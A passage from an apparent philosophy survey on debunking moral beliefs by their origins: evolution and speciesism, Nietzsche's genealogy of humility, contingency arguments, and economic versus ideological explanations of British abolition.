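Kahane grants the asymmetry in his main objection. Universal benevolence requires us to give everyone's good equal weight, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good consists in. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that it is empty without a theory of well-being. Any theory they would accept includes the claim that pain is bad, and few evaluative beliefs have a better evolutionary explanation. An animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. So the condition that disqualifies partiality also disqualifies the belief that pain is bad. The theories of well-being most likely to survive this objection are strange ones, such as the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation.

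They could not easily deny that selection explains our belief about pain, because their argument against partiality assumes that it does. A tendency to put one's own good first affects behaviour only if one also has some idea of what that good is. Selection must therefore have favoured the tendency and the idea together.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, none has an advantage over the others, and we are left with whatever reasons we had before. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that someone has brainwashed them all into thinking he is great. They shouldn't go back to their disagreement, because they have lost their reason for thinking that he is great in any way.

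Perhaps we can know by reason, independently of evolution's influence, that pain is bad. Derek Parfit seems to have thought that evolution pushed us towards this belief but that, by good fortune, we can also see on reflection that it is true. Many people would say that they can also see on reflection that they owe more to their own children, and Sidgwick said the same about egoism. Singer would not need evolution if reflection alone could show that these people are wrong. Giving up realism would not help either, because it would protect partiality as well as the belief that pain is bad.

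Introspection offers a more promising defence. Someone with a burned hand may feel directly aware of how bad the pain is, and nobody is aware in that way that their own children matter more than other people's. Kahane answers that we learn through introspection that we are in pain and what it is like, but that it is unclear how introspection could also reveal an objective badness. Still, this defence distinguishes pain from partiality, which the others do not. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer adopted it, their moral knowledge would no longer come only from the general capacity for reasoning on which they rely.

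### Favouring our own species

In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet makes a parallel argument about animals. Jaquet defines speciesism as giving more or less weight to similar interests depending on the species of the individual who has them. Most people believe that human interests matter more. Jaquet attributes this belief largely to *tribalism*, an evolved tendency to favour members of one's own group over outsiders.

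People become tribal with very little encouragement. In an experiment published in 1973, Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel divided people into two groups, told them that the division was random, and asked each to divide money anonymously among the others. Participants accepted less money for their own group if this kept the other group further behind.

Jaquet cites work by Tendayi Viki and colleagues to show that people regard animals as an outgroup. In one of their studies, British participants matched names with human-related words, such as "citizen" and "person", or animal-related words, such as "pet" and "wild". They chose animal words more often for French names than for English ones. Other studies found that people feel more empathy for an abused animal the more closely its species is related to ours.

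This evidence is weaker than it looks. The matching task shows that people associate foreigners with animals, but that doesn't quite show that they think of animals as foreigners. And people might feel more for apes than for alligators because they think apes have richer minds. *Humans First*, which reports six studies with 2,217 participants, partly addresses this second problem. Most participants put humans first even when the researchers described the animals as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. Beliefs about minds therefore can't be the whole explanation, although participants did give more weight to individuals with higher capacities when other things were equal. The studies establish that people favour humans as such, but they don't show whether tribalism is the reason.

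One of Jaquet's two arguments for the epistemic premise is that tribalism evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. This argument is open to Kahane's objection that our moral sense in general also evolved for such reasons. Jaquet responds that we have much better evidence that tribalism evolved than that a separate moral sense did.

The other argument is about tribalism's record, and it avoids Kahane's dilemma. Tribalism also produces racist beliefs, which are false, so we should distrust the other moral beliefs it produces. This casts no doubt on the belief that pain is bad. Like Vavova's example of biased hiring, the argument assumes some moral knowledge and uses it to identify a bad influence. A defender of speciesism may say that tribalism misleads us about race because race is irrelevant, whereas species is relevant. But a tendency to favour whatever group we think of as ours would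 have led us to favour humans whether or not species is relevant, so the intuition that humans matter more doesn't help us decide whether they do.

Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, traces the same belief to a second cause. Most meat-eaters think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily. This conflict between belief and behaviour produces a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and one way to relieve it is to decide that animals don't matter much. In some experiments, people credited animals with fewer mental capacities after eating beef rather than nuts, and when expecting to eat meat rather than fruit.

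Jaquet proposes subtracting whatever confidence tribalism and dissonance contribute. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone is 0.9 confident that humans matter more, and that tribalism accounts for 0.3 of this and dissonance for 0.2. Only 0.4 would then be justified. The subtraction is correct only if the two contributions don't overlap, and nobody has measured either. An undercutting defeater cannot by itself count against speciesism, so a result below 0.5 also requires that the person's remaining evidence does. Jaquet offers such evidence by appealing to our intuitions that it would be wrong to disregard the interests of peaceful, intelligent aliens and that merely biological differences, such as skin colour, are irrelevant. The alien example is weaker evidence than the principle about biology, because someone could attribute the aliens' moral standing to their intelligence.

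### When threats recede

Buchanan and Powell think our evolved psychology can produce either an exclusive or an inclusive morality, whereas selective debunkers assume that it biases us toward our own group. They compare humans to water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Hostility to outsiders likewise protected early humans from attack and infection, but deprived them of trade, marriage partners and allies. Buchanan and Powell therefore suggest that humans evolved to develop an exclusive morality when they encounter signs of disease, scarcity or dangerous outsiders, and a more inclusive one when such signs are rare. They add that this response may work more like a dial than a switch. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely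 to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome these harsh conditions and know that they have.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this:

- Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found a strong correlation across cultures between the burden of infectious disease and attitudes such as xenophobia.
- Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly.
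- Racist and xenophobic behaviour tends to increase in severe economic downturns, and outbreaks of deadly disease tend to make people favour harsh treatment of immigrants.
- Large-scale concern for slaves and animals roughly coincided with the growth in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Countries with little infectious disease also tend to be richer and better schooled, so the effect of disease is hard to isolate. The ultimatum game results suggest that markets encourage fairness towards strangers, but they don't show that an evolved response to threats is responsible. The comparison with the water flea also doesn't quite fit sudden reactions to epidemics and recessions. Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, points out that a water flea's armour is settled early and for life, and suggests that people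 can become more or less parochial at any age. Clarke also doubts that the tendency to favour one's own group is innate. Children show it at around three, but by then they have had plenty of opportunity to learn that the people who give them what they want usually look like them.

Even if the theory is right, it leaves a lot unexplained. Buchanan and Powell claim only to have identified necessary conditions for a more inclusive morality. Opportunities for trade and the absence of threats might make people civil to useful strangers, but these conditions wouldn't lead them to spend money on the welfare of farm animals, which brings them no such return.

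The treatment of women is a harder case. Women lived in the same groups as the men who denied them equal standing, so a mechanism for detecting foreign threats does not explain the denial. Clarke reports that Buchanan and Powell explain it by arguing that moral norms first evolved to solve problems among men who hunted and fought together, and that these men had nothing to gain by extending the norms to women. Clarke objects that this leaves women out of the evolution of morality almost entirely, and offers an alternative that begins with mothers. Human infants are helpless for a long time, and prehistoric births came close together, so a mother often had two or three dependent children and needed help from grandmothers, siblings and unrelated members of the group. Women may therefore have extended care well beyond mother and child long before men did. Clarke claims only that the evidence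 fits this account equally well.

Buchanan and Powell's theory also complicates selective debunking. If they are right, someone who grew up in a safe, prosperous country and finds it obvious that strangers matter might have found the opposite obvious had they grown up in a famine. Safety could be a condition for seeing that strangers matter without being evidence that they do, just as we need the lights on to see that a table is red, although they would have been on whatever colour the table was. Buchanan and Powell give some support to this comparison when they link exclusive attitudes to dogmatism and an unwillingness to examine one's assumptions. The comparison holds only if people who feel safe enough to reflect on morality can discover moral truths by doing so.

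### Can reflection leave its starting points behind?

The philosopher William FitzPatrick thinks that although evolution gave us the raw materials for thought, people who reflect carefully can follow standards that belong to the inquiry itself, as mathematicians do. His example is the Taliban's treatment of girls. We judge it wrong because it is cruel and demeaning, and because it deprives the girls of central human capabilities. If we have correctly recognised that these features make it wrong, then its wrongness partly explains our belief.

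Street rejects the suggestion that such an ability is a by-product of general intelligence, but Michael Huemer supports it with an analogy. Our ancestors gained nothing from seeing the stars, but the eyes they needed for seeing things on Earth can also see stars. The analogy is less helpful to non-naturalist realists, because light from stars reaches our eyes, while non-natural moral facts have no effects at all.

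McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, replies to FitzPatrick by building on Street's point that we can test a value only against other values. To recognise cruelty as a reason against an action, we need some prior sense of what counts as a reason, and if that sense came from earlier reflection, the same question arises about the earlier reflection. Eventually we reach inclinations that nobody reasoned their way into, which debunkers say evolution shaped. McKay compares this to a scientist who is given inaccurate data by assistants and advised simply to think about it very carefully. FitzPatrick had already complained that objections of this kind assume that our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. McKay answers that they assume only the debunker's conclusion that the starting points are suspect, which is not a claim about everything we believe after reflection.

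Shafer-Landau would look for better starting points among beliefs that are not adaptive, such as the belief that all people have equal moral value. McKay thinks this leads to a dilemma. If natural or cultural selection shaped a moral intuition, it probably doesn't track the truth, because both kinds of selection favour beliefs for reasons other than their truth. For example, the belief that everyone should have access to education may have spread because it makes societies richer. But if neither shaped the intuition, nothing has weeded out unreliable ways of forming such intuitions, the way selection weeded out bad eyesight.

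The second half of this dilemma seems hasty. McKay accepts that selection made us fairly good at reasoning about the physical world, and that we can extend this reasoning to subjects as remote as quantum physics. An intuition that came from the same general ability would not be an unexplained accident. McKay's argument does show that good reasoning isn't enough if all the moral premises are bad. It therefore matters how much of the widening of moral concern came from reasoning and how much from the premises.

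### Treating like cases alike

One kind of moral reasoning seems to require very little in the way of premises. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call it *consistency reasoning*. Someone notices that they judge two cases differently, looks for a morally relevant difference between them, fails to find one, and changes one of the judgements. Members of a tribe might reason like this:

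1. We ought to respect members of our tribe.
2. There is no morally relevant difference between members of our tribe and outsiders.
3. So we ought to respect outsiders.

Natural selection could easily explain why they accept the first premise, but the conclusion is one that it would not have favoured. It looks as though logic has taken them from an evolved attitude to an impartial one. But another member of the tribe could accept the same second premise and reason in the opposite direction:

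1. We have no duty to respect outsiders.
2. There is no morally relevant difference between members of our tribe and outsiders.
3. So we have no duty to respect members of our tribe.

This is just as valid. A third member might go on respecting only the tribe and reject the second premise, arguing that outsiders are not *ours*. All three members are consistent. Jaquet similarly argues that the belief that merely biological differences are irrelevant conflicts with the belief that humans matter more than animals, and that consistency requires us to give up one of them, but it could be either. Meat-eaters who relieve their discomfort by thinking less of animals have also made their beliefs fit their behaviour, but by shrinking their circle of concern.

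In practice, people who accept the second premise are much more likely to start respecting outsiders than to stop respecting their friends and families. But this may be because they are so strongly attached to their friends and families, and that attachment is among the things Street's argument explains best. Anyone who uses that attachment to decide which way to reason is relying on an evolved attitude, which is awkward for a selective debunker who has just told us to distrust beliefs with evolutionary explanations.

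People who want to widen the circle and people who don't will usually disagree about the second premise. Part of that disagreement is factual. If the tribe thinks that outsiders don't grieve for their children or can't keep a promise, it could learn otherwise from the evidence of a few months living with them. But someone could accept all such facts and still hold that being one of us matters in itself. The American judge Richard Posner made a similar claim about species, calling the preference for humans "a moral intuition deeper than any reason that could be given for it". No further discovery about animals would refute him. Buchanan and Powell report that people increasingly refuse to accept race, gender or religion as a relevant difference. That refusal is also a moral belief, and consistency doesn't explain why it spread. Huemer argues that it spread because people came to see its truth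 by intuition.

Selective debunking can remove a reason for rejecting the second premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is true. If tribalism explains why group membership seems to matter, then its seeming to matter is no evidence that it does. To establish the premise, we would need something like the principle that we should treat individuals alike unless there is a reason not to. Few people would reject this principle. Even parents who favor their own children can accept it, because "she is my daughter" sounds like a reason. "He is of my race" does not sound like one to most people now, though it once did to many, and we can't tell from the principle which of the two to accept.

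## Humility and pity: psychological need as the explanation

Few people now think that high birth makes someone a better person, and many admire humility, patience and forgiveness. In *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Nietzsche traced these attitudes to people who were too weak to take revenge on their rulers and needed some other way to feel that they had won. Natural selection works too slowly to explain a change in moral opinion within a few centuries, but a need that particular people had at a particular time might explain it.

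### From "good and bad" to "good and evil"

Nietzsche tells the story in the book's *First Essay*, which begins by attacking a rival account. According to writers he calls "English psychologists", people first praised unselfish acts because they benefited from them, then forgot the reason and came to think such acts good in themselves. Nietzsche objects that nobody could forget this, because unselfish acts are still useful every day. He also thinks these writers are wrong to trace the idea of "good" to the people who benefited.

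According to Nietzsche, warrior aristocrats first used "good" to describe themselves, meaning strong, rich and happy. "Bad" was an afterthought and meant common or low. His evidence is mostly etymological. The German *schlecht*, "bad", is the same word as *schlicht*, "plain", and he says that it once simply described a commoner. Some of his other derivations are guesses, such as connecting *gut*, "good", with the Goths.

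Some ruling classes also included priests, who were the warriors' rivals but poor fighters. Because they couldn't act on their hatred of the warriors, it grew. Nietzsche says that the Jews, whom he calls a priestly people, took revenge by declaring that only the poor, the weak and the suffering are good and that the powerful are damned. Christianity inherited this reversal, which he calls the slave revolt in morality. He gives no evidence of what any priest felt, and he attributes a single motive to a whole people.

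The emotion behind the revolt is resentment (Nietzsche uses the French *ressentiment*), a lasting hatred of someone against whom one can do nothing. An insulted aristocrat hits back or forgets about it, but a powerless person can take revenge only in imagination, by passing judgement. The noble starts from "I am good" and adds that other people are bad, whereas the resentful person starts from "my enemy is evil" and concludes that whoever is least like the enemy is good. Since the enemy is the noble, the new morality calls evil the same person the old one called good.

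Nietzsche illustrates this with lambs that resent birds of prey. The lambs call the birds evil and call anything unlike a bird of prey good, and he doesn't object to that. But they also suppose that a bird of prey is free to be a lamb. We say that lightning flashes, as though the lightning were one thing and the flash something it did. In the same way, he thinks, people imagine that behind a person's strength is a neutral self that can choose whether to use it. If everyone had this choice, the strong would be to blame for being fierce and the weak would deserve credit for being gentle. The weak can then call their timidity patience and their inability to take revenge forgiveness.

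Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, picks out two needs that would explain why this morality spread from the priests to a much larger population. It let people look down on their superiors and see their own powerlessness as a principled choice.

Nietzsche's best textual evidence comes from Christian writers who looked forward to watching their enemies suffer. He quotes Thomas Aquinas saying that the blessed will see the punishments of the damned and enjoy their happiness more, and Tertullian relishing the thought of governors who had persecuted Christians burning in the flames. The passages sound vengeful, but they are poor evidence of why anyone first came to value humility, because Tertullian wrote around AD 200 and Aquinas in the thirteenth century.

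The *Second Essay* adds a different need, the need for an outlet for aggression. Nietzsche argues that when conquerors forced people into settled societies, the aggressive instincts of those people lost their usual outlets and turned inwards. Bad conscience, on his account, is cruelty that people inflict on themselves because they can no longer inflict it on others. He also warns anyone who wants to judge things by their origins that the reason something came into existence and the use people later make of it are entirely different matters. Societies have used punishment, for example, to deter, to compensate victims, to humiliate enemies and even as a festival. By the same reasoning, people might have invented humility as a form of revenge and now value it for something else.

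### Who were the early Christians?

This account is very vague as history. Prescott-Couch quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams's complaint that it contains "some vaguely situated masters and slaves" and a change that has something to do with Jews or Christians. But it suggests that Christianity should have appealed mainly to people at the bottom of society.

Some ancient evidence fits this explanation. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that not many of them were powerful or of noble birth, and the pagan critic Celsus mocked Christianity as a religion for slaves, women and children. But "not many" implies that some were, and around AD 112 the Roman governor Pliny told the emperor Trajan that he had found Christians of every rank. Historians in the early twentieth century often described the first Christians as poor. Wayne Meeks, in *The First Urban Christians*, and others have since argued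 that Paul's congregations were mixed, with slaves, artisans, traders and some fairly prosperous householders. Other historians still think nearly all of them were poor.

Even if the early converts to Christianity were poor, this wouldn't tell us why they joined. They might have wanted help when they were ill, or believed that Jesus rose from the dead. Nietzsche needs evidence about their feelings, which lists of converts don't contain.

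Concern for the weak is also much older than Christianity, and rulers expressed it too. In the eighteenth century BC, King Hammurabi of Babylon, who had no masters to resent, announced in the prologue to his laws that the gods had appointed him to stop the strong from oppressing the weak. Nietzsche could correctly reply that protecting the weak is not the same as admiring weakness, but then his account explains less. Resentment might explain why people came to see meekness and poverty as merits, but it is a worse explanation of pity, which Nietzsche himself detects in the words Greek nobles used for common people.

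### Experiments on need and conviction

Psychologists can't study ancient priests, but they can test whether people hold moral convictions more strongly when they have a psychological need that the convictions would meet. The best-known experiments come from terror management theory, according to which people cope with the fear of death by holding on to their culture's values. In a 1989 study, Abram Rosenblatt, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked 22 municipal judges in Tucson to set bail for a hypothetical woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had just answered questions about their own deaths set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the others. The difference is very large, but with so few judges, a handful of unusual ones could have produced much of it.

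Later attempts to find effects of this kind have had poor results. In the Many Labs 4 project, published in 2022, researchers at 17 laboratories tried to replicate a related experiment from 1994, using about 1,550 participants. Some participants wrote about their own deaths and others about watching television. They then rated two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. The theory predicts that thinking about death will make people prefer the favourable writer more strongly. The researchers found no such effect, even in laboratories that followed advice from the original experimenters. Some defenders of the theory dispute the analysis, but it would still be unwise to base a debunking argument on these experiments.

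They also test a slightly different claim from Nietzsche's. If thoughts of death made the judges harsher, a need strengthened a value they already had, whereas Nietzsche says a need created new values. The experiments Jaquet cites, in which people who expected to eat meat credited animals with less mental capacity, are closer to his claim. They are some evidence that people adjust their beliefs to suit their needs, but far from evidence about a change that took centuries.

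### What the story would show if it were true

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu reads Nietzsche as making a debunking argument. On this reading, if Nietzsche's history is right, our admiration for meekness goes back to the motivated reasoning of vengeful priests, who would have praised meekness whether or not it was a virtue. Prescott-Couch adds that resentment may still be part of our psychology and, if so, could also distort our judgement when we look for better arguments.

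Nietzsche's main opponent, the philosopher Paul Rée, gave a history that would support the belief that unselfish acts are good rather than undermine it. He thought that people came to value these acts because others praised the acts for benefiting society. If those benefits are what make the acts good, then people were responding to the right thing all along. Whether the belief's origins undermine it therefore depends largely on which history is correct.

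Resentment may also be more reliable than it looks. It is a bad guide to an enemy's character, but it often begins with an injury, and injured people are well placed to notice cruelty. A slave who hates his master may misjudge him in many ways but still be right that the whippings are cruel. The step from "I can't retaliate" to "it is good not to retaliate" is harder to defend, because a powerless person would want to take it whether or not the conclusion was true. Nietzsche's story therefore threatens the belief that meekness is a virtue more than the belief that cruelty is wrong.

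The debunking argument also threatens the nobles' morality. Prescott-Couch points out that people who call "good" whatever they find in themselves are hardly using a reliable method. If so, the argument can't explain why Nietzsche is so much harder on the slaves. Nietzsche also often seems to deny that there are any moral facts, and someone who denies that moral facts exist can't fault the priests in particular for failing to track them. If moral truth instead depends on people's own attitudes, slaves who learned their values from priests with similar attitudes might have tracked it quite well.

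### Was Nietzsche debunking anything?

Queloz and Cueni (2019), in *Nietzsche as a Critic of Genealogical Debunking*, argue that Nietzsche was attacking the practice of discrediting values by their origins. He wrote in a notebook in 1885 that inquiring into the origin of our evaluations is not the same as criticising them. He also thought that everything people now call good, including reason and self-control, has a bloody and cruel history. If a shameful origin were enough to discredit a value, it would discredit humility, but also anything we might want to replace it with.

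In their view, Nietzsche is attacking the expectation that valuable things must have pure origins. They describe three stages of atheism. At the first, people stop believing in God but keep Christian morality, without noticing that they had relied on God to support it. At the second, people notice this and conclude that nothing has value. At the third, they realise that they were still assuming that values need a divine or otherwise pure source. Once they give up that assumption, they can affirm some of their values while knowing where those values came from.

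This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a value because its history is ugly. It doesn't answer a debunker like Kahane, who would object that the vengeful priests were going to praise meekness whether or not it was good. An attractive motive can have the same defect, as Kahane's example of the doting mother shows. Queloz and Cueni's reconstruction also includes the premise that we should avoid nihilism no matter what. That premise gives us a reason to want our values to survive, but a realist will want to know whether they are true.

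Prescott-Couch takes Nietzsche at his word that he wants to assess "the value of values" by asking what a morality expresses about the people who live by it and how it affects them. A false belief could do well by this standard. But then it is unclear why Nietzsche needs history, since he cares about what morality is like now and what it will lead to, and he insists that it has changed enormously. Similarly, an employer who cares only about what candidates can do now, and thinks their old skills are a poor guide to that, would waste time by looking into their past.

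Prescott-Couch suggests several ways history could still matter. Sometimes a morality's supporters appeal to history themselves, as when they say that the Ten Commandments have authority because God gave them to Moses, and a historian can then challenge the claim. Older moralities may also show motives that newer ones hide, much as we see what is wrong with other people's relationships more easily than with our own. Or history may show that our values come from several sources and conflict, so that someone who admires both humility and victory is bound to feel torn. None of these uses of history would settle whether humility is a virtue. The second also requires that resentment still motivate people today, and studying living people would be a more direct way to find out whether it does.

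### Could we easily have believed something else?

Even if resentment had nothing to do with it, the rise of Christian values can look like an accident. If Rome's aristocrats had kept their outlook and passed it on, we might find humility contemptible. Srinivasan, in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, uses the term "genealogical anxiety" for the worry that learning about a belief's contingent origins will discredit it. Ratcliffe (2025), in *Out of the Fly-Bottle*, describes a Christian girl who meets a Hindu classmate and realises that she would have had her classmate's beliefs if she had been born into her classmate's household.

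Williams (2000), in *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, called the history of a change in ideas vindicatory if people on both sides had reason to see the change as an improvement. The move from Newton's physics to Einstein's is an example. Einstein's theory explains the results that had supported Newton's and implies that Newton's is approximately right in familiar cases, so a follower of Newton had good reason to accept it. Williams thought that the replacement of hierarchy by liberal ideas of equality was different. Defenders of the old order didn't share the aims by which liberals judged it, so liberals didn't prevail by winning an argument. We can still say that the old order was wrong, but this means only that it fails by our standards, and Williams doubted that it was worth saying.

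Williams didn't think this should bother us. Richard Rorty had recommended irony, which meant staying committed to liberalism in politics while admitting, in reflective moments, that the commitment was an accident. Williams replied that we would be disappointed only if we had hoped to choose among all possible outlooks from a neutral position. We were never in such a position, because the history that produced our outlook also produced us.

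That may be true, but it doesn't seem to answer the girl's question. She wanted to know whether her outlook was right, and this explains only why she can't simply step outside it. A slaveholder could say just as truthfully that the same history had made both him and his opinions.

Srinivasan objects that Williams judges science and ethics differently, comparing modern physics with its closest ancestor but liberalism with a remote rival. People who consult oracles have no reason, by their own standards, to switch to physics, and a liberal who supported empire could have had liberal reasons to turn against it. If we make the same comparison in both cases, science loses the special status Williams gave it.

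She then sets out a different reply, without committing herself to it. According to *externalism*, whether a belief is justified depends on whether our way of forming it is reliable, even if we can't prove this to an opponent. Ludwig Wittgenstein, writing before space travel, imagined people who believed that humans visited the moon. He held that we could know they were wrong without sharing any standard that would settle the dispute. In the same way, some people may know other people's moral standing because they were lucky enough to grow up with an outlook that is right about it. Less lucky people can make the same claim for their own outlook, but they don't have this knowledge.

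The obvious objection is that this is circular. Srinivasan answers that the circle is less empty if an outlook can explain why other people don't share it. A defender of humility might say that Roman nobles were too invested in their own superiority to see humility's value. But Nietzsche's nobles can also explain why others disagree with them, by saying that the weak needed consolation. Srinivasan grants that religious and magical outlooks can pass this test too. Externalists may well be right that we can know things we can't prove to everyone, but their view doesn't help someone find out whether they are lucky enough to have such knowledge.

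Ratcliffe treats the anxiety as a social problem. On this view, people feel it because they live under unequal institutions that seem fixed and then discover that those institutions could have been different, so the remedy is to change society. This might explain why the discovery upsets some people so much. But a fairer society's history could also have gone differently, and a thoughtful child there could still ask whether its values were right.

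### When the belief also has reasons behind it

Learning what caused a belief can make us reconsider it even if the cause itself has no bearing on whether the belief is justified. Prescott-Couch takes this point from the philosopher Roger White and gives the example of someone who realises that they think classical music is valuable only because everyone around them does. They see that they have never thought about whether it is valuable. A friend who asked "Why are you so sure?" would have had the same effect. Learning later that the belief had some other cause wouldn't restore their confidence, because they would still lack reasons for the belief.

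Someone who discovers that they admire forgiveness because revenge has always been too risky for them is in a similar position, unless they also have reasons to admire it. If they have seen a feud ruin two families, for example, or noticed that people who hurt others are often frightened or misinformed, the discovery removes only the confidence that came from the need. Prescott-Couch compares this to the case of a king who claims to rule by divine right. If there is no God, the king loses that justification, but he may still have authority because his subjects would be fighting each other without him.

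This overlooks the possibility that the need also affects how good the reasons seem. People who can't retaliate have a motive to find the arguments for forgiveness convincing, so it helps to know whether someone who can retaliate finds them convincing too. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who was born a slave, taught that we should not return injuries. So did Marcus Aurelius, who as Roman emperor could have had almost anyone killed. Marcus had read Epictetus, so he didn't reach the view independently, but an inability to take revenge can't explain why he found it convincing.

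## The abolition of slavery: economic and political interest as the explanation

Unlike Nietzsche, who traced moral beliefs to the needs of the powerless, Karl Marx traced them to the interests of the powerful. In *The German Ideology* (written 1845–46), Marx and Friedrich Engels claimed that the ruling ideas of every age are those of its ruling class, because whoever controls a society's wealth also controls the means of spreading ideas. Jamaica's slave-owning planters also ran the island's assembly and courts, and unsurprisingly, respectable opinion there accepted slavery.

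Marx's theory applies to the abolitionists too. Pleasants explains in *Did Marx really think that capitalism is unjust?* that, on the best reading of the theory, a society's economic structure supplies the concepts its members use to judge anything. They don't simply believe whatever benefits them economically. Capitalism depends on workers who own their labour and sell it by contract, so people who live under it think in terms of self-ownership, free choice and equality before the law. By those standards hardly anything is worse than slavery. A British mill owner could sincerely condemn it and, by the same standards, regard the wages he paid as a fair bargain.

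The philosopher Allen Wood reads Marx as holding that an economic structure also determines what *is* just within it. The abolitionists would then have been right about slavery in a capitalist economy, but Romans who accepted slavery would not have been mistaken. Pleasants defends the more modest claim that the structure determines only which standards people use. A debunker needs this version because it leaves open whether those standards are any good.

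### Did slavery stop paying?

The simplest economic explanation of abolition is that Britain gave up slavery once it no longer served its economic interests. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's industrial revolution, and that the new industrialists then turned against slavery. The old sugar islands were losing ground to French competitors, their soil was wearing out, and their protected market kept sugar expensive in Britain. When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, the planters were already producing more sugar than they could sell. Williams accepted that many abolitionists were sincere, but he thought historians had greatly exaggerated their importance.

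An essay in The New York Review of Books explains why Williams's argument mattered to later historians. John Stuart Mill had thought that "the spread of moral convictions" could sometimes prevail over material interests, and abolition was the obvious example. If Williams was right, abolition does not support Mill's view.

Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 with *Econocide*, whose title sums up his argument that Britain had destroyed a thriving part of its own economy. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* draws on his figures and those of other historians. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, just when Parliament banned the slave trade.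 In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. The decline looks much more like an effect of abolition than a cause of it.

Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's decline thesis discredited, which is slightly too strong. The historian David Beck Ryden has since revived part of it, arguing that overproduction had driven sugar prices so low by 1807 that many planters were in real difficulty. The trade figures don't rule this out, because a record harvest can start a glut. But Williams described a long decline, not a few bad years, and most planters fought the ban.

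### What it cost

After 1807 Britain spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that this campaign, together with the end of Britain's own slave trade and slavery, cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They put rich countries' development aid that didn't have to be spent on the donor's goods at 0.23 per cent of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mainly of disease, and Britain's searches of foreign ships contributed to war scares with the United States and Spain.

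Warships, diplomacy and legal proceedings make up only 0.05 of the 1.8 percentage points. The £20 million that Parliament paid to slave owners in compensation makes up another 0.09. Most of the rest is a guess at how much more business Britain would have had if it had kept buying and selling slaves. The eight items in their table add up to 1.95, not the 1.78 they give as the total, and the difference equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa. Even if the true figure is half theirs, abolition was very expensive.

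A country can lose money on a policy that enriches the people who pushed for it, so it also matters whether the abolitionists themselves lost money. The core of their movement was middle-class Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the established Church of England, such as the Baptists and Methodists. Like everyone else, they paid higher taxes and more for sugar, and those in trade lost customers. In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers told Parliament that they expected to lose exports to Africa if it banned the slave trade, but asked for the ban anyway. Kaufmann and Pape think that almost no one in the empire gained economically except the slaves themselves and sugar growers in the East.

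Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, likewise rejects the view that the trade died out naturally as industrial capitalism grew, and argues that people who had come to think it unconscionable ended it deliberately. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports Gwee and Tan's study of parliamentary votes on whether to withdraw the navy's anti-slavery patrols. The study found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for keeping the patrols.

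All this makes it hard to believe that Britain abolished slavery to make money. It doesn't show where the ideology came from.

### Why people acted when they did

Kaufmann and Pape say that by the mid-eighteenth century most Britons had long regarded slavery as a violation of every man's right to liberty, yet there was no significant movement against it until the early 1780s. So the belief that slavery is wrong and the campaign to end it may need different explanations.

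Kaufmann and Pape's explanation of the campaign is not very flattering to the Dissenters. The Dissenters saw slavery as one of several connected evils for which God would punish England. They thought the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church were all parts of the same corrupt system, and attacking slavery was a way of attacking the rest of it. Kaufmann and Pape describe the Dissenters' programme for the slaves as closer to cultural imperialism than to respect for equals. The Dissenters never came close to a majority, and in 1807 their three largest groups made up about 3.5 per cent of adults. They succeeded because the main parties were evenly matched and sometimes needed their support. In 1807 the ruling elite wanted to improve its reputation, and in 1832 Dissenters and their allies gave the Whigs their winning margin and could demand emancipation in return.

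The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah offers honour as a rival explanation. Moral arguments against slavery had long circulated without changing behaviour, and he argues that people finally acted when they felt that slavery disgraced them. British workers, for example, took it as an insult to manual labour. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books was unconvinced, arguing that although ridicule helped to end duelling and the binding of Chinese girls' feet, it is almost unthinkable that slavery could have ended the same way.

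Fear of divine punishment and wounded pride are poor guides to moral truth. But someone who fears that God will punish England for slavery already thinks that slavery is wrong. The fear explains why the Dissenters acted with such urgency much better than it explains why they held that belief.

### Class interest or a longer reach?

The historian David Brion Davis thought class interest could shape a moral movement even when its members weren't trying to profit. In *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975), he noted that many leading abolitionists were Quaker merchants and manufacturers, who needed a disciplined workforce at home. By treating slavery as a uniquely terrible form of labour, they made wage labour in the new factories look free by comparison. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, also supported the laws of 1799 and 1800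 that banned workers from organising. Davis thought this happened without a plot, because the abolitionists' social position made some kinds of suffering easier for them to see than others.

Thomas Haskell objected in two 1985 articles that this explains very little. If the abolitionists neither intended to protect their class nor knew they were doing so, it is unclear how the benefit to their class could have caused their beliefs. Haskell agreed that capitalism produced the new humanitarian feeling, but explained the connection differently. He argued that people learned from taking part in markets to keep promises to strangers, plan years ahead and think about the distant effects of their actions, and that this changed what they felt responsible for.

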